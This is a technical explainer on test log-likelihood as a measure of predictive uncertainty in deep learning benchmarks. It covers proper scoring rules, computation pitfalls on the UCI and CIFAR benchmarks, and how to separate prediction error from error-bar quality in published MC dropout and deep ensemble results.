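# Test log-likelihood as a measure of predictive uncertainty in deep regression and classification benchmarks

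## What test log-likelihood measures and where the benchmarks came from

Test log-likelihood is a score for probabilistic predictions. For each case in a held-out test set, a model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, it gave to the true answer. The test log-likelihood is the average of these scores, and higher is better. Papers on uncertainty in neural networks usually report it alongside an ordinary measure of error and use it to rank methods for estimating the uncertainty in a network's output.

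Researchers have treated a higher test log-likelihood as a sign of better uncertainty estimates. A well-known table in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) includes results on the Boston Housing data, where the task is to predict the median home price in each of 506 districts. The test log-likelihood was −2.46 for their own method, MC dropout, and −2.57 for a rival called probabilistic backpropagation. Gal and Ghahramani described their results across ten data sets as a significant improvement in "both RMSE and uncertainty estimation".

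The gap is 0.11 nats (units of natural logarithm). Since e^0.11 is about 1.12, MC dropout put roughly 12% more density on the true price, in geometric mean. This could be because its central predictions were closer to the true prices, its error bars had a better overall width, its error bars were wider for the houses that were harder to predict, or the shape of its distribution fitted better. The fifty or so houses in each test set may also have happened to suit it. The score alone doesn't show whether the gap came from better error bars, which is what "better uncertainty" suggests.

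### The basic terms

A predictive distribution is the full probability distribution that a model gives for an unseen answer. For one Boston district it might be a bell curve centred on 22 (thousand dollars) with a standard deviation of 3, where an ordinary network would return only the 22. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, define the score for a model trained on data D and tested on N new cases. With the inputs x written in, it is

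TLL = (1/N) · Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, D)

Many papers report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which reverses the sign so that lower is better. The −2.46 above appears elsewhere as 2.46.

For a classifier, p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the picture shows a cat, the case scores log 0.8 = −0.22. At 0.5 it would score −0.69, and at 0.01, −4.61. No class probability exceeds 1, so zero is a perfect score. For a numerical target, p is a density, which can exceed 1 when the distribution is narrow. Regression scores can therefore be positive, and zero has no special meaning.

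Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the predicted mean and the true value, in the units of the target. If predictions for two houses are off by 3 and 4 thousand dollars, the RMSE is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.5 thousand dollars. RMSE uses only the mean of the predictive distribution, so doubling every error bar would leave it unchanged.

The literature often conflates calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 90% intervals for the prices of a thousand houses, about 900 of the true prices should fall inside them. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of their accuracy, so an interval of ±2 is sharper than one of ±6 even if it misses the true value. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui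 and Raftery, 2007) states the aim of forecasting as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

They also give an example that is relevant to the Boston numbers. At each step, a number μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and predicts exactly that distribution for the outcome. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of outcomes. Over 10,000 simulated draws, both forecasters passed the usual calibration check, which in effect tests whether prediction intervals of every size contain the outcome as often as they should. Their expected log-likelihoods are −1.42 for the ideal forecaster and −1.77 for the climatological one. This gap of 0.35 nats is three times the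 one on Boston Housing, even though the calibration check does not distinguish the two forecasters.

### What the Gaussian score rewards

Most regression methods in this literature state a Gaussian, or something close to one. For a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log density at the true answer y is

log p(y) = −½ log 2π − log σ − (y − μ)² / 2σ²

The first piece is a constant, −0.92. The term −log σ rewards narrow distributions: halving σ earns 0.69 nats, whatever the answer turns out to be. The last term charges for the miss, measured in units of σ, and the charge grows with the square. Suppose the prediction is off by 3 thousand dollars:

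| Stated σ | Constant | −log σ | Charge for the miss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.92 | 0.00 | −4.50 | −5.42 |
| 3 | −0.92 | −1.10 | −0.50 | −2.52 |
| 9 | −0.92 | −2.20 | −0.06 | −3.17 |

The best σ for a single case equals the size of the prediction error, |y − μ|. A σ one third that size lowers the log-likelihood by 2.9 nats, while a σ three times that size lowers it by 0.65, so the penalty for overconfidence is much larger. The separately published appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) justifies the score by these two penalties, one for excessive uncertainty and one for too much confidence in a poor predicted mean. The formula does impose both penalties, but it also depends on the error itself, so a model that reduces its errors scores higher even if its error bars are no better than before.

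### The case for the score

The theoretical argument for log-likelihood is a good one. Suppose the true answers follow a density p and the model states a density q. In the long run the average score is the integral of p log q, which splits into two parts:

∫ p log q = ∫ p log p − KL(p ‖ q)

The first part does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So the model with the smaller divergence has the higher expected score, and no prediction has a higher expected score than the true distribution.

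The true distribution p is unknown in practice, but if the test cases are independent draws from it, the law of large numbers implies that the average test score converges to the expected score as the test set grows. Deshpande and colleagues point out that this holds even if the model is badly wrong. The test set must still be large enough for the average to be close to the expected score.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when its expected value is best only if the stated distribution is the true one. A forecaster judged by such a score has no reason to state anything other than an honest belief. For example, if a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, the expected log score is −0.61 for stating 70% and −0.76 for stating 90%. The difference of 0.15 nats is exactly the divergence between the two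 forecasts. The linear score, which is the raw probability placed on what happens, looks just as natural but is improper, because the same forecaster would do best by stating 100%.

The log score and the Brier score, a squared error on class probabilities, are both strictly proper. The log score differs in that it depends on the prediction only through the density at the observed outcome. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 theorem of José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper score with this property is the logarithm up to a scale factor and a term that does not depend on the forecast. Whether this property is an advantage is debatable. Some atmospheric scientists have wanted a score that gives credit for placing probability near the outcome, which the log score does not do. The log score is still widely used. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus grades its users with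 it, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

Test log-likelihood is a strictly proper score, so the true distribution does best in expectation. In practice, both distributions being compared are wrong, and the expected score ranks them by their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true one. This divergence combines errors in centre, width and shape into one number. Deshpande and colleagues warn that two distributions can have a small divergence without having similar means or variances.

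### The UCI protocol

The regression tables are based on those in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015). A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, while an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. The distribution after seeing the data is called the posterior, and the network predicts by averaging over it. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for all but very small networks, so most methods in the field approximate it. Probabilistic backpropagation does so with a separate Gaussian for each weight.

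They tested the method on ten public regression data sets, which researchers now call the UCI benchmark after the repository at the University of California, Irvine. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest sets. They trained on a random 90% of the cases and tested on the other 10%, repeating this with 20 random splits, but only five for Protein and one for Year. Each method made 40 passes over the training data. They rescaled inputs and targets to mean zero and variance one for training, and undid the scaling of the targets before scoring.

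| Data set | Cases | Inputs | Test cases per split (10%) | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 308 | 6 | 31 | 20 |
| Boston Housing | 506 | 13 | 51 | 20 |
| Energy Efficiency | 768 | 8 | 77 | 20 |
| Concrete Strength | 1,030 | 8 | 103 | 20 |
| Wine Quality Red | 1,599 | 11 | 160 | 20 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 8 | 819 | 20 |
| Power Plant | 9,568 | 4 | 957 | 20 |
| Naval Propulsion | 11,934 | 16 | 1,193 | 20 |
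| Protein Structure | 45,730 | 9 | 4,573 | 5 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 515,345 | 90 | about 51,500 | 1 |

Half of these datasets have fewer than 2,000 cases. Boston Housing was already an old standard, taken from a 1978 economics paper on the demand for clean air. *The Boston Housing Dataset*, a page from the Delve archive for comparing learning methods, calls most published comparisons on it "somewhat suspect" because they were run outside Delve's controlled set-up.

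Hernández-Lobato and Adams reported test log-likelihood under the heading "Predictive performance". They tested the quality of the uncertainty separately, in an active learning experiment. A small network started with 20 training cases and added nine more, one at a time. One arm added the case with the highest predictive variance, and the other added a random case. If the variances are informative, the first arm should learn faster. On Boston Housing it did, with a final RMSE of 5.48 against 6.72 for random choice. Later work mostly did not copy this part of the paper, which tested the uncertainty by using it to choose data.

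### How log-likelihood became the measure of uncertainty

Gal and Ghahramani reused the data sets, the splits and the network size. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting. MC dropout also switches off random units at prediction time, runs the network many times and averages the results. The spread of those results, plus a constant noise variance tuned on validation data, gives the error bar. They argue that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, with almost no extra work for anyone already using dropout. The experiment's stated aim was to compare uncertainty quality across methods. When introducing the UCI table, they wrote of the log-likelihood that "Uncertainty quality can be determined from this quantity as well".

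The appendix also states, "We can show that the dropout model is not calibrated." It explains that dropout approximates a Gaussian process, an older probabilistic model whose uncertainty depends on assumptions about the data and can come out on a different scale for each data set. It suggests rescaling the uncertainty. An uncalibrated model can easily have the higher log-likelihood in a comparison, so dropout's −2.46 should not be taken as a sign of good calibration.

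Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) next introduced deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The method trains several networks, five by default, from different random starts and averages their predicted distributions. Each network is trained directly on NLL and outputs a variance as well as a mean, so the predicted noise can vary between inputs. The method is not derived as a Bayesian one, but it became the baseline that Bayesian methods had to beat. The paper reused the UCI set-up, called NLL a popular metric for predictive uncertainty, and described scoring rules as "rewarding better calibrated predictions over worse". That description is true with all else equal, but it omits sharpness, which proper scores also reward and which accounted for the whole gap between the two forecasters in the example from Gneiting and colleagues.

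The paper's classification results have the same ambiguity. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from one network to ten cut NLL from 0.959 to 0.789 and the error rate from 22.2% to 18.7%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues credit the ensemble with better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates. Both may have improved, but a more accurate network tends to have a higher log-likelihood even if its uncertainty estimates are no better.

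The practice then spread quickly. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) refers to "the popular UCI benchmark", and Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, count it among the most popular experiments for judging approximate inference. The benchmark has remained in use through several generations of methods. *TabResFlow* (2025) keeps the 20, five and one splits on nine of the data sets, with NLL as the main score. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) uses NLL as its primary metric on eight of them, but also measures calibration error directly.

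Recent papers still use the same data sets, but the protocol has changed. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* divides the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. *HybridFlow* (2025) cites the 2015 and 2016 papers for its standard protocol but splits the data 80/20. *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also splits most data sets 80/20, and warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in other publications because performance varies so much between splits.

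### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The usual classification benchmarks are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32×32-pixel colour photographs that Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both by labelling part of a much larger image collection. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 1,000 test images per class, while CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, such as aquarium fish and wardrobe, with 100 test images per class. A model that assigns equal probability to every class would have an NLL of log 10 ≈ 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and log 100 ≈ 4.61 on CIFAR-100.

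The original deep ensembles comparison used CIFAR-10 only as a source of unfamiliar images for a network trained on digits. The field later shifted so far towards image classification that the thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) criticised Bayesian deep learning, including its own work, for overemphasising it at the expense of regression. The image sets do have one practical advantage over the UCI sets, which is that everyone uses the same 10,000 test images, so two papers that report NLL on CIFAR-10 have at least scored their models on the same data.

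## Computing the score so that two results can be compared

A shared test set does not make two scores comparable, because the same trained model can yield different numbers depending on how its outputs become a log-likelihood. On Boston Housing one such choice, the units of the target, moves the score by 2.2 nats, which is twenty times the gap between MC dropout and probabilistic backpropagation. The calculation for a regression model runs as follows:

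1. Run the model on a test input. A single network needs one run, while a method that samples networks needs T runs. Each run gives a mean and a noise variance.
2. Convert the means and variances to the units in which the score will appear.
3. Evaluate each run's density at the true answer, average the T densities, and take the log.
4. Average over the test cases, then over the train-test splits.

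The last step, summarizing scores across splits, leaves a choice between the mean and the median. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* reports a mean of −2.46 and a median of −2.34 on Boston. Switching from mean to median would raise the score by 0.12 nats, slightly more than the method's lead over probabilistic backpropagation.

### Averaging over sampled networks

For a Bayesian neural network, T sampled sets of weights w₁, …, w_T stand in for the posterior:

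log p(y | x) ≈ log [ (1/T) Σ p(y | x, wₜ) ]

In the MC dropout version, every pass shares one noise standard deviation σ, and pass t predicts ŷₜ:

log p(y | x) ≈ logsumexp( −(y − ŷₜ)² / 2σ² ) − log T − ½ log 2π − log σ

Log-sum-exp is the log of a sum of exponentials. Code computes it safely by factoring out the largest term first. Without that step, the densities underflow in many situations, according to *Computing the posterior predictive distribution*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan. In 32-bit arithmetic, a Gaussian density rounds to zero once the prediction error exceeds about 14 standard deviations. If that happens on every pass, the score for the case is minus infinity.

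A common mistake is to average the log densities from each pass instead of taking the log of the average density. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality means the average of the logs is never higher than the log of the average, and it is usually lower. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) defines the computed score as the log of the mean density, and *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) always uses this score for evaluation.

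Averaging the log-likelihoods of an ensemble's members, instead of taking the log of their average probability, can erase the ensemble's entire measured benefit. The average of the logs is the average score of the individual members, so combining them cannot improve it. If the ten ImageNet networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were about equally good, averaging their logs would have left the NLL near the single network's 0.959 instead of 0.789.

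Even the correct formula comes out too low, on average, when T is finite. The average density is an unbiased estimate, but its log is not. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, give the approximate bias, where p̂ is the estimated density and p the exact one:

bias ≈ −Var(p̂) / 2p² = −v² / 2T

Here v is the standard deviation of the density across passes, divided by its mean. The second form assumes independent passes; correlated passes are equivalent to fewer independent ones. If v = 1, the bias is −0.05 nats with 10 passes and −0.005 with 100. Random errors partly cancel over many test cases, but this bias doesn't cancel because it has the same sign in every case.

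Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, provide a clean illustration. Their method makes repeated predictions with a network whose normalisation layers use a different random batch of training data each time. They scored it on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of passes:

| Passes T | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
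| Reported log-likelihood | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| −0.28 − 0.08/T | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.285 | −0.28 |

The 1/T rule fits every entry to within rounding. The ordinary network scored −0.32, so the method does worse with one pass, the same with two and better with more.

Outliers need many more passes. Gustafsson and Villani derive the bias for a Gaussian model with known noise and an uncertain mean, and find that it grows exponentially with the squared distance of the test point from the predicted centre. In one dimension, if the variance of the uncertain mean is a quarter of the noise variance, their formula with 100 passes gives a bias of about −0.001 for a point one noise standard deviation from the centre and −0.14 for a point five away.

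Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, found worse errors, with estimates sometimes off by hundreds of nats even with a million samples. The problem grows with the mismatch between training and test data, the number of uncertain parameters or other hidden quantities, and the size of the test set relative to the training set. The size of the test set should not matter for the UCI tables, because they score each test case separately.

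Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, advise against subtracting the predicted bias. The formula is accurate only when the bias is small, it underestimates the bias when a few samples dominate, and the correction adds noise. Increasing T until the score stops changing is safer. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2020), in *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation*, used 10,000 passes on the UCI sets.

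None of this applies to a deep ensemble whose users will deploy the same five networks. Those networks are the whole model rather than a sample from something larger, so the score is exact.

### A mixture or a single Gaussian

Averaging Gaussian densities gives a mixture, which can have several peaks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the ensemble's mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, because quantiles and probabilities are then easier to compute. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) does the same. With M members, the matched mean and variance are

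μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ  and  σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

Suppose two members predict means of 0 and 4, each with standard deviation 1. The matched Gaussian has mean 2 and variance 5. The scores depend on where the true answer falls:

| True answer | Mixture | Matched Gaussian | Average of the logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y = 0 | −1.61 | −2.12 | −4.92 |
| y = 2 | −2.92 | −1.72 | −2.92 |

The mixture scores higher than the single matched Gaussian when one member is right, but lower when the truth lies between the members' predictions. If outcomes came from the mixture, its average log-likelihood would be −2.05, compared with −2.22 for the Gaussian. In practice, neural networks often disagree because each is wrong in a different direction, and then the Gaussian can score higher.

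Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared ways of turning posterior samples into a forecast and recommend the mixture. They require the approximation to converge to the model's own predictive distribution as the number of samples grows, which a single Gaussian generally does not do. They acknowledge that an approximation that fails this test can still forecast better when the model is wrong, but they would rather fix the model. Either forecast is legitimate for a benchmark, but the two are different, so a table that mixes them should disclose it. The original deep ensembles table compares ensembles scored with a matched Gaussian to dropout scores copied from Gal and Ghahramani, who used the mixture.

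Brach and colleagues give an idea of the size of the effect. They scored MC dropout both as a mixture and as one Gaussian, whose mean and variance they approximated analytically in a single pass:

| Data set | NLL, mixture | NLL, single Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| Energy | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Yacht | 2.35 | 2.11 |
| Naval | −4.36 | −3.60 |

They conclude that the two approaches do not differ significantly. That is fair for most of their nine data sets but not for Naval, where the gap is 0.76 nats and the standard errors are 0.01. Some of that gap may come from the analytical approximation rather than the change in shape.

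### Units of the target

Most code, like that of the original UCI protocol, trains on a standardised target, which means dividing by its standard deviation s. A density is probability per unit of the target, so changing the unit changes the density. The conversion is

log-likelihood in original units = log-likelihood in standardised units − ln s

Boston's 506 house prices have a standard deviation of about 9.2 thousand dollars. Standardising them adds ln 9.2 ≈ 2.22 to the test log-likelihood, so MC dropout's −2.46 becomes about −0.24. If prices were measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, it would be −9.37. A paper that scores its model in standardised units but copies its baselines from the older tables, which use thousands of dollars, would appear to improve on them by more than two nats even if its model were no better.

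The RMSE gives a quick check on units. On Boston, an RMSE near 3 goes with a log-likelihood near −2.5, and an RMSE near 0.3 with one near −0.3. Any other pairing suggests that the two columns use different units. When converting, s must come from the training part of each split, because the code divided by that value. For a model trained on the log of the target, the correction subtracts ln y from each case's log-likelihood, so no single constant can replace it.

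The shift cancels when one method's score is subtracted from another's in the same units, but averages over data sets remain hard to interpret. Across the ten data sets in Lakshminarayanan et al., NLL averages 1.45 for MC dropout and 1.11 for deep ensembles, a reduction of 23%. Stating Boston prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars would add 0.69 to both averages and turn the 23% into 16%. The difference of 0.34 nats would stay the same, but more than half of it comes from Naval, where the ensembles' NLL is 1.83 nats lower. On four of the other nine sets, the two methods are within 0.05 nats of each other.

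### Normalised scores

The mean standardised log loss, which Gaussian process researchers often report, is the model's NLL minus that of a trivial forecast. The trivial forecast is a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the training targets, the same for every test case. A change of units shifts both NLLs equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. Zero means the model is no better than the trivial forecast, and lower is better. On Boston, the trivial forecast has an NLL of about 3.64, so MC dropout's 2.46 becomes roughly −1.2.

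Teye and colleagues instead normalise the score so that 0 is the score of the same kind of network with one constant variance for all inputs, tuned on validation data. A score of 100 corresponds to the best possible variance for each test case, chosen using the true target value. A negative result means the predicted variances did worse than the constant one.

On Boston their method scored 10.5, MC dropout 5.5 and a third Bayesian method 1.8. Few scores exceeded 10, and some were well below zero: −36 for their own method on Concrete and −42 for MC dropout on Yacht. These numbers isolate the value of input-dependent variance far better than the raw score does. However, as Teye and colleagues acknowledge, the upper bound cannot be reached. If the noise really were Gaussian and constant, a perfect forecaster would score 0, and a score of 100 would be 0.64 nats higher. The bounds also depend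 on each method's predicted means, so a 10 for one method and a 5 for another are not on quite the same scale.

### Signs, constants, floors and clips

The sign of a score is easy to misread on the UCI datasets. For example, MC dropout's result on Naval has been published both as a log-likelihood of 3.80 and as an NLL of −3.80. Some of the Bayesian literature, including Vehtari and Bockting, also sums the score over cases, whereas the deep learning tables average it.

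The constant ½ log 2π, or about 0.92, does not affect training, so authors often write it as "constant" and programmers often leave it out. PyTorch's built-in Gaussian loss omits it by default. Reporting that training loss as a test NLL makes the model look 0.92 nats better than it is.

Networks that predict their own variance need a floor to stop it from collapsing to zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add a minimum variance such as 10⁻⁶, which is a standard deviation of 0.001. This caps the score for any case at 5.99 nats in the units where the floor applies. The floor also limits the penalty for an overconfident miss, but a prediction at the floor that is off by 0.1 still loses 5,000 nats, enough to lower the average over 51 Boston test cases by 98. The floor matters most where the target has very little noise or repeats a few exact values. It can also be learned, and *Fully Offline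 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an ensemble that learns its minimum and maximum log-variance during training.

Classifiers have a similar problem when the probability of the true class rounds to zero and the code clips it to a small value. A clip at 10⁻⁷ caps the loss on an image at 16.1 nats, and a clip at 10⁻¹⁵ caps it at 34.5. Ten such images among CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would add 0.016 to the average NLL with the first clip and 0.035 with the second. Computing log probabilities directly from the logits, the network's raw outputs, makes the clip unnecessary.

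### What to state

A reader can reproduce a test log-likelihood only if the paper states:

- the sign, and whether the figure is a mean or a sum over test cases;
- the number of passes or ensemble members, and whether the score uses the mixture or a matched Gaussian;
- the units of the target, with s if they are standardised;
- whether the Gaussian constant is included;
- any variance floor or probability clip, with its value and units;
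- the splits, and whether the figure is a mean or a median over them.

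## Separating prediction error from stated uncertainty in regression

MC dropout beat probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) by 0.11 nats on Boston Housing, which could reflect better predictions or better error bars. The published tables are enough for a rough answer because they list RMSE beside the log-likelihood. RMSE determines the best log-likelihood a model could have reached with a single error-bar width for every case. The reported log-likelihood minus that figure is roughly what the model's own error bars added.

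### The constant-variance baseline

Keep a model's predictions, discard its uncertainty, and put a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ around every prediction. The mean squared miss is RMSE², so the average score over the test set is

average score = −½ ln 2π − ln σ − RMSE² / 2σ²

A larger σ costs more through the middle term and saves on the last one. The two effects balance at σ = RMSE, where the last term equals −½. The result is the constant-variance baseline:

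baseline = −ln(RMSE) − 1.419

The baseline for a regression model is the test log-likelihood of a Gaussian forecast that keeps the model's predictions and sets the variance for every case to the test mean squared error. This is the highest score that a Gaussian with those predictions and a single width can reach on that test set. A model that beats its baseline must have error bars that vary usefully from case to case, or a predictive distribution whose shape fits the data better than a Gaussian. If a model scores below its baseline, it would have scored higher with one well-chosen constant width than with its own error bars.

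The table below applies the formula to the results in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. The baseline columns are not in the paper and were calculated from the published RMSE figures.

| Data set | PBP RMSE | PBP baseline | PBP reported | Dropout RMSE | Dropout baseline | Dropout reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 4.12 | −2.83 | −2.84 | 4.02 | −2.81 | −2.80 |
| Protein | 4.73 | −2.97 | −2.97 | 4.36 | −2.89 | −2.89 |
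| Wine | 0.64 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.62 | −0.94 | −0.93 |
| Year | 8.879 | −3.60 | −3.60 | 8.849 | −3.60 | −3.59 |
| Concrete | 5.67 | −3.15 | −3.16 | 5.23 | −3.07 | −3.04 |
| Boston | 3.01 | −2.52 | −2.57 | 2.97 | −2.51 | −2.46 |
| Energy | 1.80 | −2.01 | −2.04 | 1.66 | −1.93 | −1.99 |
| Yacht | 1.02 | −1.44 | −1.63 | 1.11 | −1.52 | −1.55 |

Kin8nm and Naval are missing because the paper rounds their RMSE too coarsely. Naval's RMSE is printed as 0.01, so it could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the baseline between 3.88 and 2.78.

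On Power, Protein and Wine, both methods are within about 0.01 nats of their baselines. Dropout's lower RMSE accounts for all of its 0.08-nat lead on Protein, 0.03 of its 0.04-nat lead on Wine, and about 0.025 of its 0.04-nat lead on Power, where the remainder is about the size of the rounding error. Better uncertainty estimates therefore explain almost none of dropout's lead on these datasets.

On Boston, the two RMSEs are nearly equal, so accuracy explains only 0.01 of the 0.11-nat difference, and the rest must come from the error bars or the shape of the distribution. On Energy, the lower RMSE alone would give dropout a lead of 0.08 nats, but the reported lead is 0.05, so after accounting for RMSE, dropout's distribution did slightly worse than PBP's. On Yacht, PBP has the lower RMSE but also the lower log-likelihood, because its score is 0.19 nats below its baseline.

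The baseline is approximate in two ways, which shift it in opposite directions. First, the published RMSE is an average over 20 splits, and the log of an average is larger than the average of the logs. The formula therefore gives a slightly lower value than the average of 20 separate baselines would. The difference is about half the square of the ratio between the RMSE's standard deviation across splits and its mean. This is 0.001 nats on Power and 0.04 on Boston, where dropout's RMSE has a mean of 2.97 and a standard deviation of about 0.85.

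Second, the baseline uses the test RMSE, which no model knows in advance. For dropout on Boston, the formula gives −2.51. The best score a fixed width could reach is −2.47 if the width is chosen for each split in hindsight, and −2.55 if one width is used for all 20 splits. Dropout's reported −2.46 is above this range, while PBP's −2.57 is below its own range of −2.49 to −2.56. Dropout's distribution looks better than PBP's on Boston, though 51 test cases per split are few to judge by.

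### What a wrong width costs

The same formula gives the price of an error bar that is too wide or too narrow. Let the stated standard deviation be r times the RMSE. Subtracting the resulting score from the baseline leaves

cost = ln r + 1/(2r²) − ½

Since the baseline falls by ln k when RMSE grows by a factor k, any such cost converts into an equivalent loss of accuracy.

| Stated σ ÷ RMSE | Cost in nats | Same cost as an RMSE higher by |
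| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 124% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.2 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 37% |

Near the right width, the loss in log-likelihood is roughly (r − 1)², so moderate errors in width lower the score only slightly. Error bars that are all 20% too wide lower it by only 0.03 nats, about as much as a 3% reduction in RMSE raises it. Most gaps between neighbouring methods on the UCI sets are of this size, so small differences in accuracy can easily hide differences in width that a user would care about. PBP's shortfall of 0.19 on Yacht is larger, equivalent to the loss from a constant width about two-thirds too large or one-third too small.

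A model's log-likelihood can therefore improve while its uncertainty estimates get worse. Suppose model A has an RMSE of 3.0 and constant-width error bars of exactly the right size, which gives a log-likelihood of −2.52. Model B has an RMSE of 2.7 and error bars that are 20% too narrow, yet its log-likelihood is higher, at −2.47.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) noted in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* that dropout matched or beat its rivals' log-likelihood on all ten data sets but also had the lower RMSE on nine, so it was unclear whether the gain came from a better estimate of the function or of the variance. The baselines support this doubt on Power, Protein and Wine, but much less so on Boston.

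### Error bars that vary with the input

MC dropout uses a single noise variance for all inputs, while a deep ensemble predicts the noise variance separately for each one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that on Energy the ensemble had a worse RMSE than dropout (2.09 against 1.66) but a better NLL (1.38 against 1.99). Boston showed the same pattern with smaller differences, with an RMSE of 3.28 against 2.97 and an NLL of 2.41 against 2.46.

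The next table gives each method's margin, meaning its reported log-likelihood minus its baseline.

| Data set | Ensemble RMSE | Ensemble baseline | Ensemble reported | Ensemble margin | Dropout margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 2.09 | −2.16 | −1.38 | +0.78 | −0.06 |
| Yacht | 1.58 | −1.88 | −1.18 | +0.70 | −0.03 |
| Year | 8.89 | −3.60 | −3.35 | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Boston | 3.28 | −2.61 | −2.41 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
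| Concrete | 6.03 | −3.22 | −3.06 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Protein | 4.71 | −2.97 | −2.83 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Power | 4.11 | −2.83 | −2.79 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Wine | 0.64 | −0.97 | −0.94 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Dropout always stays within 0.07 nats of its baseline. The ensemble does better than its own baseline on every dataset, by almost nothing on Wine and by 0.78 nats on Energy. Allowing for the spread between splits would reduce the Boston and Yacht margins by roughly 0.05 nats.

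Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored the ensemble as a single Gaussian per case, so its margin over dropout cannot come from a better distribution shape and must come from widths that vary between inputs and are narrower where the errors are smaller. On Energy, the ensemble's higher RMSE lowers its log-likelihood by 0.23 nats relative to dropout, yet it still scores 0.61 nats higher, so its error bars contribute 0.84 nats more than dropout's.

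Suppose, for example, that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 for half the buildings and 3.0 for the other half. The overall RMSE is then 2.13, and the baseline is −2.18. A model that assigns each building the correct standard deviation scores 0.81 nats higher. A margin like the one on Energy therefore suggests that the network is far more accurate for some buildings than for others, and that its predicted variances identify which ones.

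That is real information about uncertainty, but it does not show that the ensemble is calibrated. If all of the ensemble's widths were 20% too narrow, correcting them would add only about 0.06 nats to its margin of 0.78.

Ensembling does not account for the whole margin either, because the comparison with dropout changes both the number of networks, from one to five, and the variance, from constant to learned. An appendix table reports a single network trained to output a mean and a variance. On Energy, its NLL of 1.61 is already 0.38 nats better than dropout's, with an RMSE of 2.11. Using five networks improves the NLL by a further 0.23 and barely changes the RMSE. On Boston, the single network's NLL of 2.55 is within 0.02 of its baseline, and nearly all of the margin appears only with the ensemble.

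The same appendix contains a comparison that exaggerates the value of learned variances. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error and used the spread of their predictions as the only measure of uncertainty. The NLL was 9.54 on Energy and 17.28 on Boston, and they presented these results as clear evidence for learning the variance. But five networks trained on the same data agree far too closely for their spread to represent the noise in the data. Giving these predictions, whose RMSE was 1.61 and 3.09, one constant standard deviation per dataset could have lowered the NLL to about 1.90 and 2.55. Learned variances still give a lower NLL than that control, but by about 0.5 and 0.1 nats instead of 8 and 15.

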